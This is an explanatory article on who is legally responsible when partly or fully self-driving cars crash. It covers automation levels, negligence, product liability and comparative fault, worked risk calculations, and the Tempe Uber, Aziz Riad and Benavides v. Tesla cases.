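# Who is responsible when a self-driving car crashes, and what risk models can show

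## Who can be held responsible, and by what rules

Liability law for self-driving cars determines who pays, and sometimes whom the state punishes, when a car that fully or partly drives itself hurts someone. In an ordinary crash, one of the drivers is usually responsible. With automation, companies, software and office staff take over work the driver used to do, and people disagree about which of them should be held responsible.

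Suppose a car with its automation switched on is travelling down a city road at night at 40 miles an hour. A pedestrian steps out between two street lamps, away from any crossing. The car brakes too late and hits her, seriously injuring her.

Many people and companies might be held responsible for this crash. The car may have a supervisor, the person who must watch the system or be ready to take over. This is usually the car's owner, or a paid employee in a test vehicle. The owner may also be someone other than the supervisor, who lent the car out or ignored a software update. A passenger is not normally responsible, unless they did something like grab the wheel. The manufacturer sold the finished vehicle, and the developer, which may be the same company, made the driving software. Other firms supplied the cameras and the brakes. A driverless taxi also has an operator, the company that runs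 the fleet, and often a remote assistant, who advises the car from an office when it gets stuck. The pedestrian, who crossed in the dark, and the road authority, which put the lamps far apart, might also be responsible.

Other drivers can also contribute to a crash. In October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to the robotaxi company Cruise. *Operational Agency* (2026) uses this crash to show how hard it is to analyze negligence when the driver's seat is empty.

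An injured person can start by suing several parties. FreightWaves' *Autonomous trucking faces growing product liability risks* describes claimants' lawyers taking a "kitchen sink approach" and suing everyone up the supply chain. In some cases, nobody may have to pay. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, argues that existing law can handle most of these crashes, but acknowledges that some machine behaviour is hard to attribute to the operator or manufacturer, particularly when no one can identify a single design flaw or programming mistake.

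### Who was driving

The usual terms for describing driving automation come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, a global association of engineers. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation).

At Level 2 the system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the human must watch the road constantly and is still the driver. People commonly call this driver assistance, although SAE keeps that name for Level 1, where the system either steers or controls speed, but not both. From Level 3 upwards an automated driving system (hardware and software together) does the whole driving task while it is on. At Level 3 the human may look away but has to take over when the system signals. At Level 4 nobody has to take over, and the person in the front seat counts as a passenger and may be asleep. The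 system works only within its operating conditions (the roads, speeds and weather it was designed for) and brings the car to a safe stop if it reaches their limits. Level 5 would do the same on any road that a typical human driver could manage, but nobody sells it yet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

Supervised and driverless cars now share American roads. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) classes as Level 2, meaning the person at the wheel is responsible at all times. In July 2026 Tesla posted a video of a 93-year-old woman using it to run errands and visit her family. She would still have been the driver if the car had hit a pedestrian. Tesla's support page requires her to monitor the road, as Osmonbekov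 (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, and the company added the word "Supervised" only after California regulators accused it of misleading customers.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs cars with nobody at the wheel, so its riders have about as little to do with the driving as bus passengers. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that the service operated in 14 cities in September 2026. Waymo's cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month in California alone, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

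The Congressional Research Service lists Level 3 as available in select passenger cars since 2021, but *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a page that federal crash investigators at the NTSB updated in April 2026, describes current consumer cars as having nothing above Level 2. Level 3 may be scarce partly for legal reasons. If the system asks for help too late, or the human fails to respond, both the manufacturer and the human may face claims. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports in *Self-Driving Vehicles* that some carmakers have retreated from Level 3 because of this.

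SAE International assigns the roles at each level as a technical matter and expressly leaves legal roles aside, so the level alone doesn't determine who is liable. The roles depend on the system's design and the instructions to the user, whatever the user actually does. A driver who stops watching the road still has that role and is neglecting it. The manufacturer sets the level, which can't be determined by observing the car, so a Level 2 system that drives a thousand miles without a mistake is still Level 2. The level applies to whichever feature is on at a given moment, and one car can pass through several levels in one trip, so someone has to establish what was switched on in the last seconds before the crash.

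A court can learn from the car's automation level who was supposed to be watching the road. It must decide separately whether that person was watching and whether the manufacturer could reasonably have relied on them to do so.

### The legal routes to compensation

The United States has no federal statute on who pays when a self-driving car crashes, as Greenberg Traurig notes, so state law governs claims, and most of it was written with human drivers in mind. California is a good example because it has the largest test fleets and because the Judicial Council of California publishes the instructions, written in fairly plain English, that the state's judges read to civil juries.

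Negligence is liability for harm that results from failing to take reasonable care. In the textbook version, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that he breached it, that she suffered harm, and that the breach caused it. In California, the judge decides whether a duty exists. The jury then uses the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024) to decide whether the defendant was negligent, whether the claimant suffered harm, and whether the negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing it.

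*Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on traffic rules and software for automated vehicles, describes drivers' duty to pedestrians as an asymmetrical duty to drive defensively and anticipate what others might do. A driver breaches this duty by taking less care than a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same circumstances, which here include the dark and the missing crossing. The analysis of causation naturally starts with the but-for question, which is whether the pedestrian would have escaped injury if the defendant had taken care. A supervisor who was texting has breached his duty, but if the pedestrian stepped out so late that no driver could have stopped or slowed the car, his texting did not cause her injuries and the negligence claim against him fails.

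The texting supervisor need not be the only cause of the crash. Under the Judicial Council's instruction on multiple causes, *CACI No. 431. Causation*, a claim can succeed where one party's negligence combined with other causes, including those that are nobody's fault, such as the darkness.

Companies can be negligent as well. Under the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2025), a claimant may sue whoever carelessly designed, made, supplied, installed, inspected, repaired or rented out a product. A developer that never tested its software on unlit roads might lose such a claim.

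Product liability makes those who manufacture or sell a product liable for harm caused by a defect in it, and the pedestrian can use it even though she never bought the car. Greenberg Traurig sorts the likely arguments into design defects (software that fails to predict what pedestrians will do), manufacturing defects (a faulty sensor) and failure to warn (not disclosing where the system does not work). Much of product liability is strict, meaning that it does not depend on proof of carelessness. A manufacturer that took every sensible precaution can still lose if a sensor left the factory broken and that led to the crash. The claimant does not have to prove what the engineers knew and when, but she does have to prove a defect, which may be harder with driving software.

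Vicarious liability is legal responsibility for someone else's act. The standard example is an employer, who must pay for harm an employee negligently causes on the job. This covers a paid test driver, and probably a remote assistant who gives the car bad advice. Some states also hold a car's owner liable for the negligence of someone who drives it with the owner's permission. Whether the doctrine covers driving software is much less clear, because a program is not an employee and, under ordinary law, cannot be negligent. Someone hit by a driverless car therefore has to prove that the company was negligent or its product was defective, unless the law changes so that courts judge the company as if it were the driver.

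A claim against the road authority falls under separate rules. The Judicial Council of California's verdict forms include one for a "dangerous condition of public property", with its own defence for an authority that acted reasonably.

Comparative fault divides damages among the parties by percentage. California's Supreme Court adopted it in 1975. The Judicial Council's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* quotes the decision, which rejected the older "all-or-nothing" rule that could leave a careless claimant with nothing. Jurors now give each responsible person or company a share, and the shares must total 100%. *CACI No. 1207B. Strict Liability* extends this to parties who settled early or were never sued. If the pedestrian's losses come to $10 million and the jury assigns 50% of the fault to the supervisor, 30% to the manufacturer and 20% to her, she can recover $8 million. Her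 share counts against her even on a strict product liability claim, but under *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* the defendant must prove that she was negligent and that her negligence helped cause her harm. In 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla's Autopilot partly responsible for a fatal crash and ordered the company to pay $243 million.

In California, a defendant can owe all of the recoverable medical costs and lost wages but only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. A rich defendant assigned a small percentage of the fault may therefore pay much more than that percentage of the total damages.

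### How sure a jury must be

The Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western states, sets the standard for civil cases at "more probably true than not true", which most people read as anything above 50%. Its *6.5 Reasonable Doubt* requires the evidence in a criminal case to leave jurors "firmly convinced" of guilt. If the evidence makes it 65% likely that the supervisor was looking at his phone, that can be enough to make him pay damages but is far too little to convict him.

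A claim with several elements can pass the more-likely-than-not test on each element but fail it as a whole. Suppose jurors think it 70% likely that the supervisor was careless and 70% likely that care would have prevented the injury. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Legal theorists call this the conjunction problem and have argued about it for decades. Jurors generally consider the elements one at a time, and nobody asks them to multiply the probabilities.

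### Paying, guilt and blame

After a single crash, one party can owe damages, another can be guilty of a crime, and a third can be morally to blame. In an extended version of the example, the supervisor was reading messages while driving a company car on a work errand. The developer's engineers had known for a year that the system tended to miss pedestrians in dark clothes, and a manager had postponed the fix to meet a launch date.

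A prosecutor might charge only the supervisor, since traffic crimes are mostly about what drivers do. His employer might have to pay damages because it is vicariously liable, although it did nothing careless, and in practice its insurer would pay. Many people would blame the manager most, who may never appear in criminal or civil court. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors similarly charged the test driver and not the company.

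Moral blame can still affect legal responsibility. When California courts consider exempting a class of defendants from the general duty of care, the factors they weigh include "the moral blame attached to the defendant's conduct", the foreseeability of the harm, and the cost and availability of insurance.

### What a risk model is

A risk model is a calculation of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, given stated conditions. In its simplest form:

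risk = probability × severity

When several outcomes are possible, the model adds up the products. Negligence law has a similar calculation. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident times the resulting loss. California jurors aren't given this formula, but they may consider how likely an injury was when they decide whether someone was negligent.

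For questions of responsibility, it is often more useful to know how much one factor changes the probability of harm. Here are some invented numbers for the night-time crash. If the supervisor is on his phone, the chance of a collision is 0.6 and the chance that a collision is fatal is 0.5, so the risk of death is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If he is watching, the chance of a collision falls to 0.1. The chance that a collision is fatal also falls, to 0.2, because he would at least have braked before hitting her. The risk of death is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so his inattention added 0.28. All of these numbers would change with better street lighting or a slower car, so the result means little unless those conditions are stated. We also cannot infer from any such number that he owed her a duty to watch.

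Risk models have four uses in the debate over self-driving cars. Investigators use them to reconstruct crashes. Video and vehicle logs leave some uncertainty about speeds and positions, and a model can show how well different versions of events fit the evidence. Engineers use them to compare the car with a reference driver, a model of how a competent human would have acted in the same situation. For instance, they can simulate the encounter many times with different human reaction times and count how often the pedestrian escapes. Some people would also use risk models to divide responsibility by working out how much each party's conduct raised the chance of harm, though converting those increases into the percentages of fault a jury assigns requires further assumptions. Companies and regulators use them to judge a whole fleet by comparing its crash rate per mile with the rate expected of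 human drivers over similar miles. A fleet's average over millions of miles doesn't show what went wrong in a particular crash, which is what the pedestrian has to prove.

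## The view that the person supervising the car is responsible

On this view, whoever agreed to watch the car should be held responsible for the harm it causes when they fail to watch. American law takes a similar position by default. In 2022, after California prosecutors charged a Tesla driver over two deaths, the federal road safety regulator NHTSA said that all state laws hold human drivers responsible for operating their vehicles (Krisher and Dazio, 2022, *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash involving Autopilot*).

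The supervisor knows before the trip begins that he must watch the road. In *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page of the Model S manual, Tesla warns of mistakes that "require immediate driver intervention" and instructs owners to "always pay attention to the roadway". It tells Model Y owners that learning the system's limitations is "your responsibility". An owner who reads this and then switches the system on can hardly claim that he wasn't told to supervise it. As the driver, he also owes pedestrians a duty of care that doesn't depend on his agreement with Tesla.

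The person supervising the car is also usually the last person who can prevent the crash. The engineers finished their work months earlier and cannot see the road ahead of the car. Learned Hand's test compares the burden of a precaution with the expected loss from not taking it. Looking up from a phone takes almost no effort, so it is hard to think of a clearer case of carelessness under this test than failing to do so.

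Excusing supervisors would probably also make them worse at supervising. A driver who expects the manufacturer to pay for every crash has less reason to put the phone away, a problem insurers call moral hazard. The threat of prosecution gives drivers more reason to watch the road. Carrier Management (2023) reported that experts saw the California charges as a warning that drivers cannot leave the driving to systems like Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance.

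Two California juries sided with Tesla in 2023. In the first case, a Model S swerved into a curb and injured its driver. Jurors said afterwards that Tesla had given adequate warnings and that driver distraction was to blame. The other case was the first American trial over a death allegedly caused by Autopilot. In 2019, Micah Lee's Model 3 veered off a highway east of Los Angeles at 65 miles an hour, hit a palm tree and caught fire. Lee died, and his two passengers, including an eight-year-old boy, were badly hurt. The plaintiffs asked for $400 million plus punitive damages. Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. Carrier Management (2023) reported that the jury found for Tesla by nine votes to three on the fourth day of deliberations.

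The Lee verdict supports this view less than it seems to. The court asked the jurors only whether a manufacturing defect had affected the steering, so they did not find Lee at fault or decide whether Autopilot's design encouraged inattention. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, still thought both verdicts showed juries treating the human in the driver's seat as "where the buck stops". In 2025, however, the Miami jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* held Tesla partly responsible.

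### The Tempe crash

The death of Elaine Herzberg is the most thorough test of this view. An Uber test car killed her in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. Federal investigators reconstructed the crash almost second by second in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. It was driving itself around a test route at about 44 miles an hour, just under the limit. Rafaela Vasquez, the paid test driver, sat at the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

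The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software then repeatedly changed how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
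| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

The software never classified the woman walking across the road as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. Uber had also not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, although the company's test drivers routinely encountered them.

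At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds it calculated that steering would no longer prevent a collision, and it still did not brake. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they had programmed a one-second delay whenever an emergency called for braking harder than a limit of about 0.7 g. During that second the system would check the hazard or the test driver would take over, but no alarm sounded to tell the driver to do so. After the delay, the car would brake at the limit only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though braking harder would have softened the impact.

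The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez began to steer with 0.02 seconds left, the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking. Uber had it switch off whenever the automated driving system was on, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the encounter with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates somewhat how well the system would have worked.

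Even with all this switched off or badly designed, an attentive supervisor would probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB accepted that a good driver might not have seen Herzberg as early as the sensors did, because the road had just come out of a curve. But it calculated that someone watching the road would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start to react. Vasquez looked up about one second before impact. Footage from inside the car showed that she had been looking down towards the bottom of the center console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and had glanced there 23 times in the last three minutes.

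Vasquez's streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using Uber's tablet, but its data showed no interaction. Her lawyers later said she was looking at a work messaging program on one phone while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

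Uber had made a lapse like this more likely and more dangerous. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each test car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. It filmed its test drivers but seldom checked the footage, even after catching 18 of them breaking its phone policy in less than a year. It had no safety division. Nobody had reprimanded Vasquez, who had completed the route 73 times with the system on and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

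Herzberg's conduct also contributed to the crash. Arizona law required her to yield to the car, signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet away, and the methamphetamine level in her blood strongly indicated impairment. The road's design was also a problem, because decorative brickwork on the median looked like a path. The city removed the brickwork after the crash.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It also listed contributing factors: Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of test drivers and failure to guard against their complacency; Herzberg's crossing; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and it did not quantify how much each party contributed. Federal law also bars its reports from civil suits for damages over the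 crash. A civil jury with the same facts could have assigned Uber the largest percentage of fault without contradicting the NTSB's findings.

### Who faced charges

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the charging decision to Yavapai County. Its chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), concluded in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but did not explain why. She warned that the video of the collision was probably misleading and asked for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

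In 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer answered that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, and that a crash was then only a matter of time.

Both had a point, but only Vasquez was on trial, and the criminal court could not divide responsibility between her and Uber by percentage, as a civil jury can. It is also much easier to prove beyond reasonable doubt that one woman was looking at a phone than that a staffing decision made months earlier was a crime. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of how much of the responsibility was hers.

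Unlike Vasquez, who was paid to watch an experimental car, the limousine driver Kevin Aziz Riad was using driver assistance that anybody could buy. In December 2019 his Tesla left a freeway with Autopilot on, ran a red light in the Los Angeles suburb of Gardena at 74 miles an hour and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors brought what appears to be the first American felony case against a driver using this kind of system. The charging documents didn't mention Autopilot, as Krisher and Dazio noted, so they described him no differently from any other driver who had run a red light.

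Aziz Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. His lawyer had tried to get the charges reduced to misdemeanors, arguing that the same driving would have earned him a traffic ticket if nobody had died, but the judge disagreed. Riad could have gone to prison for more than seven years. He received two years of probation, with terms that included 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*.

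Aziz Riad also has to pay about $23,000 in restitution. The court announced this in December 2023, on the same day Tesla recalled more than two million cars to fix the system that checks whether drivers are paying attention (Fortune, *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000*, 2023). The victims' families sued both him and Tesla.

### Whether anyone can do the job

The main objection to this view is that people are bad at watching machines that rarely fail. The NTSB reviewed research on air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants, and found that operators in all three grow complacent and are worse at spotting failures when failures are rare. People therefore tend to supervise a driving system less well as it becomes more reliable. The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and had found drivers relying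 too heavily on automation in two earlier crashes, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, thought Uber's managers had become complacent too, since they dropped the second employee when everything seemed to be going smoothly.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the legal side of this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human can end up taking the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over the failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447, where much of the early blame fell on operators and pilots who were struggling with confusing automation.

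In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin accept that a duty to intervene makes sense as long as a person who pays attention can prevent crashes, but they doubt that this will remain true as cars improve. Someone who almost never has to act will struggle to stay alert and to recognise the few situations that the car gets wrong. If he has no real chance to intervene, blaming him for a crash amounts to blaming him for bad luck, because thousands of other people behaved the same way in their cars and got home safely. A duty to watch would also take away much of the benefit for people who cannot drive, such as the blind.

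These arguments conflate two excuses, that the supervisor had no time to react and that nobody can keep watching for hours. The first doesn't really apply to Vasquez, since an attentive person would have had at least two seconds to react. The second is more plausible in her case but doesn't cover everything she did. If she was watching the show, as prosecutors maintained, she did much more than let her mind wander.

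A lifeguard's job is also dull, but we would blame a lifeguard who was watching television while a child drowned. We would also blame the pool's operator if it had kept the lifeguard on duty all day without a break. Uber's rules let test drivers work for up to four and a half hours without a break. After the crash, Uber required a break after two hours and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift.

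Some invented numbers can separate the two excuses. Suppose that a car gets into 100 emergencies it can't handle, and that an attentive supervisor would have time to prevent a crash in 80 of them. If the supervisor looks away 34% of the time, as Vasquez did, and emergencies come at random moments, he will miss about 27 of those 80. The case for holding him responsible is strongest for these 27 crashes, because he could have prevented them by watching. The other 20 emergencies would end in a crash even if he were watching. Some real failures are probably like this. Tesla warns that a Model S "can suddenly swerve even when driving conditions appear normal".

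Defenders of the view reply that the car can make people pay attention. In the example, a monitoring system that cut the time spent looking away to 5% would reduce the 27 missed chances to four but would not affect the other 20.

How well driver monitoring works depends on what the system measures. TechSpot reports that Tesla used to check that the driver was applying some force to the steering wheel, and now uses a camera inside the car. Force on the wheel doesn't show that the driver is paying attention. A Tesla engineer testified that Aziz Riad had a hand on the wheel, yet the car's data showed that nobody had touched the brakes in the six minutes before he ran the red light. A camera can detect that a driver is looking at a phone, but not that a driver looking at the road is thinking about something else.

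After the Tempe crash, Uber went back to two people per car and installed a camera system that chimes when the test driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a manager. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the problem. They also weaken the case for holding the person supervising the car solely responsible, because a company that could have detected inattention and chose not to bears some of the responsibility.

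### Handing control back at Level 3

At Level 3 the driver may stop watching the road, so responsibility often depends on the few seconds in which the car hands control back. When the system nears the limit of its operating conditions, perhaps because a traffic jam is clearing or rain is starting, it issues a takeover request with lights and sounds that become more insistent. If the driver doesn't take over within a set time, the car stops itself with its hazard lights on. Under UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule for these systems, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to stop.

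Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot became the first system approved under that regulation when German regulators cleared it in 2021. It originally worked only in heavy highway traffic, in daylight and good weather, at up to 64 kilometers an hour (40 miles an hour). At that speed a car covers about 180 meters in ten seconds. Ten seconds is plenty of time for someone to put down a phone when a traffic jam is clearing, but it is too long when a pedestrian steps out 30 meters ahead, because the car will reach her in under two seconds. The system has to respond to her by itself and keep driving safely while it waits for the human to take over.

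If the car hits someone before it has signalled the driver to take over, he has a strong defence, since he was entitled to look away. If he sleeps through the signal and another car runs into his stopped Mercedes, he has clearly neglected his duty, though the manufacturer might still have to explain why the car stopped where it did. The hardest case is a crash one second after he takes the wheel, because he is the driver again but may not yet have worked out what is happening around him.

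Mercedes let drivers watch videos or play games while Drive Pilot was on, but required them to remain ready to take over when the car asked. German law also requires them to take over unprompted when it is obvious that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. This is an odd demand to make of someone who is allowed to watch a film. A driver might lose a lawsuit because he missed the first drops of rain, even though he was not required to be watching the road.

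News reports, including *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, often said that Mercedes would take full responsibility for crashes with Drive Pilot on. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reads this commitment much more narrowly. He thinks Mercedes accepted liability for defects in its product, which the law already imposed on it, and did not promise to take the blame whenever the system was driving. Someone would still have to prove a defect, which can take years of expensive engineering analysis, and in the meantime the driver would be easier to blame. If Koopman is right, drivers who relied on the headlines were taking a bigger legal risk than they knew.

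Courts may not get many chances to settle this, because European carmakers are giving up on Level 3, at least for now. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the new S-Class in January 2026 and has since dropped it from the updated EQS. BMW is not offering its version on the facelifted 7 Series (Padeanu, 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*). Stellantis, which owns Fiat, Peugeot and Jeep, shelved its system before selling it (凤凰网, 2026, *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉*).

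Legal risk is only part of the reason. BMW cites weak demand, and few drivers wanted to pay Mercedes thousands of euros for a system that worked mainly in traffic jams. Mercedes's replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, can drive from one address to another, through city junctions and traffic lights as well as on highways. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver remains responsible throughout.

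## The view that the manufacturer is responsible for a defective product

The owner of a car with a Level 2 system is responsible for the driving, but the manufacturer is still responsible for the system. Those who would hold the manufacturer liable point out that it decides in advance which roads the system will switch on for, how the car checks that the driver is watching, what the brakes respond to and what the system is called in advertisements. The owner can leave the system off but can't change these choices.

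The manufacturer also knows far more about the system's failures than any owner. A driver learns from his own near misses, while the company can collect data on near misses from every car it has sold and look for a pattern. When it finds one, it can fix all the cars. Tesla, for example, carried out its December 2023 recall with a software update. Convicting a driver, by contrast, changes how one person behaves and perhaps deters a few others.

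On this view, a manufacturer is still responsible for a careless design when the driver was also careless. Carmakers fit seat belts and airbags because they know that some drivers will make mistakes. The research on complacency therefore counts against the manufacturer too. If people predictably stop watching a machine that rarely fails, a company that depends on their constant attention has good reason to expect that their attention will lapse.

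### Three kinds of defect

Florida law recognises three kinds of product defect. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) applied them to driving software in *Benavides v. Tesla*, which ended in the Miami verdict against Tesla.

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from the company's own design. Suppose a worker mounts the front camera of one car two degrees off centre, so the software registers pedestrians as being on the sidewalk when they are in the road. The claimant can prove the defect by comparing that car with the specification.

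A car with a design defect was built as the company intended. Suppose engineers design a model to ignore stationary objects at high speed so that it won't brake for road signs and bridges. The claimant has to show that this choice made the car unreasonably dangerous. If she succeeds, every other car of that model has the same defect.

A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger that isn't obvious, such as a system's tendency to miss motorcycles against a low sun. In Florida, an adequate warning must mention the consequences. Judge Beth Bloom, who presided over *Benavides*, found Tesla's dashboard messages about keeping hands on the wheel closer to instructions than warnings, because they didn't mention injury or death.

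Driving software doesn't fit neatly into the first two categories. Engineers train much of it on examples instead of writing every rule, and it can learn a mistake that nobody intended. The *Benavides* plaintiffs argued that such a mistake might count as a manufacturing defect. Bloom rejected this because they had no evidence that the car in the crash differed from what Tesla meant to build. She explained that a manufacturing defect is an error in making a particular item, not a flaw in the whole product line. Copies of a software version are normally identical, so on her reasoning a learned mistake will nearly always be a design defect, which is harder to prove.

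### Two tests for a bad design

Florida courts use two tests for a defective design, and a claimant may rely on either or both. Under one of them, the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in another way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

With driving software, those expectations come partly from the manufacturer. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in a 2017 talk that owners would be able to sleep in their self-driving cars in about two years. NHTSA later criticised the name Autopilot as misleading. But in a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, only 47 of 675 drivers, about 7%, thought the car could drive itself. It is harder to say what the other 93% expected the car to do at an unlit junction while the driver looked at the floor, and many had probably never thought about it.

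Under the risk-utility test, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and not using it made the product not reasonably safe. The test is close to Learned Hand's test for negligence.

In an example with invented numbers, a carmaker has sold a million cars with a system meant for motorways, but drivers can switch it on anywhere. The company could use map data to block it on other roads. The maps, testing and updates would cost $40 per car over the car's life. The average owner would also lose convenience worth $60 by not having the system on other roads, bringing the total cost of the block to $100 per car.

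Each car has a 1 in 20,000 chance, over its life, of a serious crash on an ordinary road with the system on. Such a crash costs $6 million on average in deaths, injuries and damage. Some of these drivers would have crashed anyway, so assume that the block would prevent half of the crashes. The expected saving is:

1/20,000 × 0.5 × $6 million = $150 per car

Across the million cars, the block would cost $100 million and prevent 25 of the 50 expected crashes, saving $150 million. A jury that accepted these numbers could reasonably find the unblocked design defective.

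The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the block prevents half of the crashes. If it prevents only a quarter, the saving falls to $75 per car and the unblocked design looks defensible. The saving equals the cost of the block if it prevents one third. The system might also prevent some crashes on ordinary roads, for instance by keeping a tired driver in his lane, and the block would remove that benefit. If that benefit were worth more than $50 per car, the block would no longer be worthwhile.

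Florida law doesn't require jurors to do this calculation, and a manufacturer doesn't have to choose the safest possible design. But the calculation shows what the two sides need to argue about. In *Benavides*, they argued at length about whether the driver would have crashed anyway.

### The crash in Key Largo

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, thinking its driver assistance would help on his 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo. On April 25 he was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with hardly any lighting. Autopilot was on and limited the car to 45 miles an hour on roads like this one, so McGee pressed the accelerator and took it up to 62. The car continued to steer. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard showed a warning that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

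He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. The car had detected the sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it didn't brake or sound an alarm. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact and gave only a visual alert. The Model S hit the Tahoe and pushed it into Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

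McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance that took 11 seconds to cover at his speed. He knew that the car wouldn't stop for stop signs, but he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and believed it would stop for a parked car.

Tesla had a record of McGee's earlier inattention. Autopilot sounded warnings when it detected signs that a driver wasn't paying attention, and locked out drivers who ignored them. McGee had 23 of these lockouts, called "strikeouts" in the court papers, in three months, including one on his final drive. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that a lockout lasted only until the driver put the car in park and then back into drive, which McGee often did.

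Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla. They argued that Autopilot was defective because:

- it worked on roads like Card Sound Road, although the manual said that its steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads
- it monitored drivers too weakly, mainly by checking for hands on the wheel
- it neither braked nor warned McGee about obstacles that the car had detected

They could show that Tesla had been told about the first problem. In 2017, after an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, the NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla was one of six companies it wrote to, and did not respond. Cadillac's Super Cruise already worked only on mapped roads.

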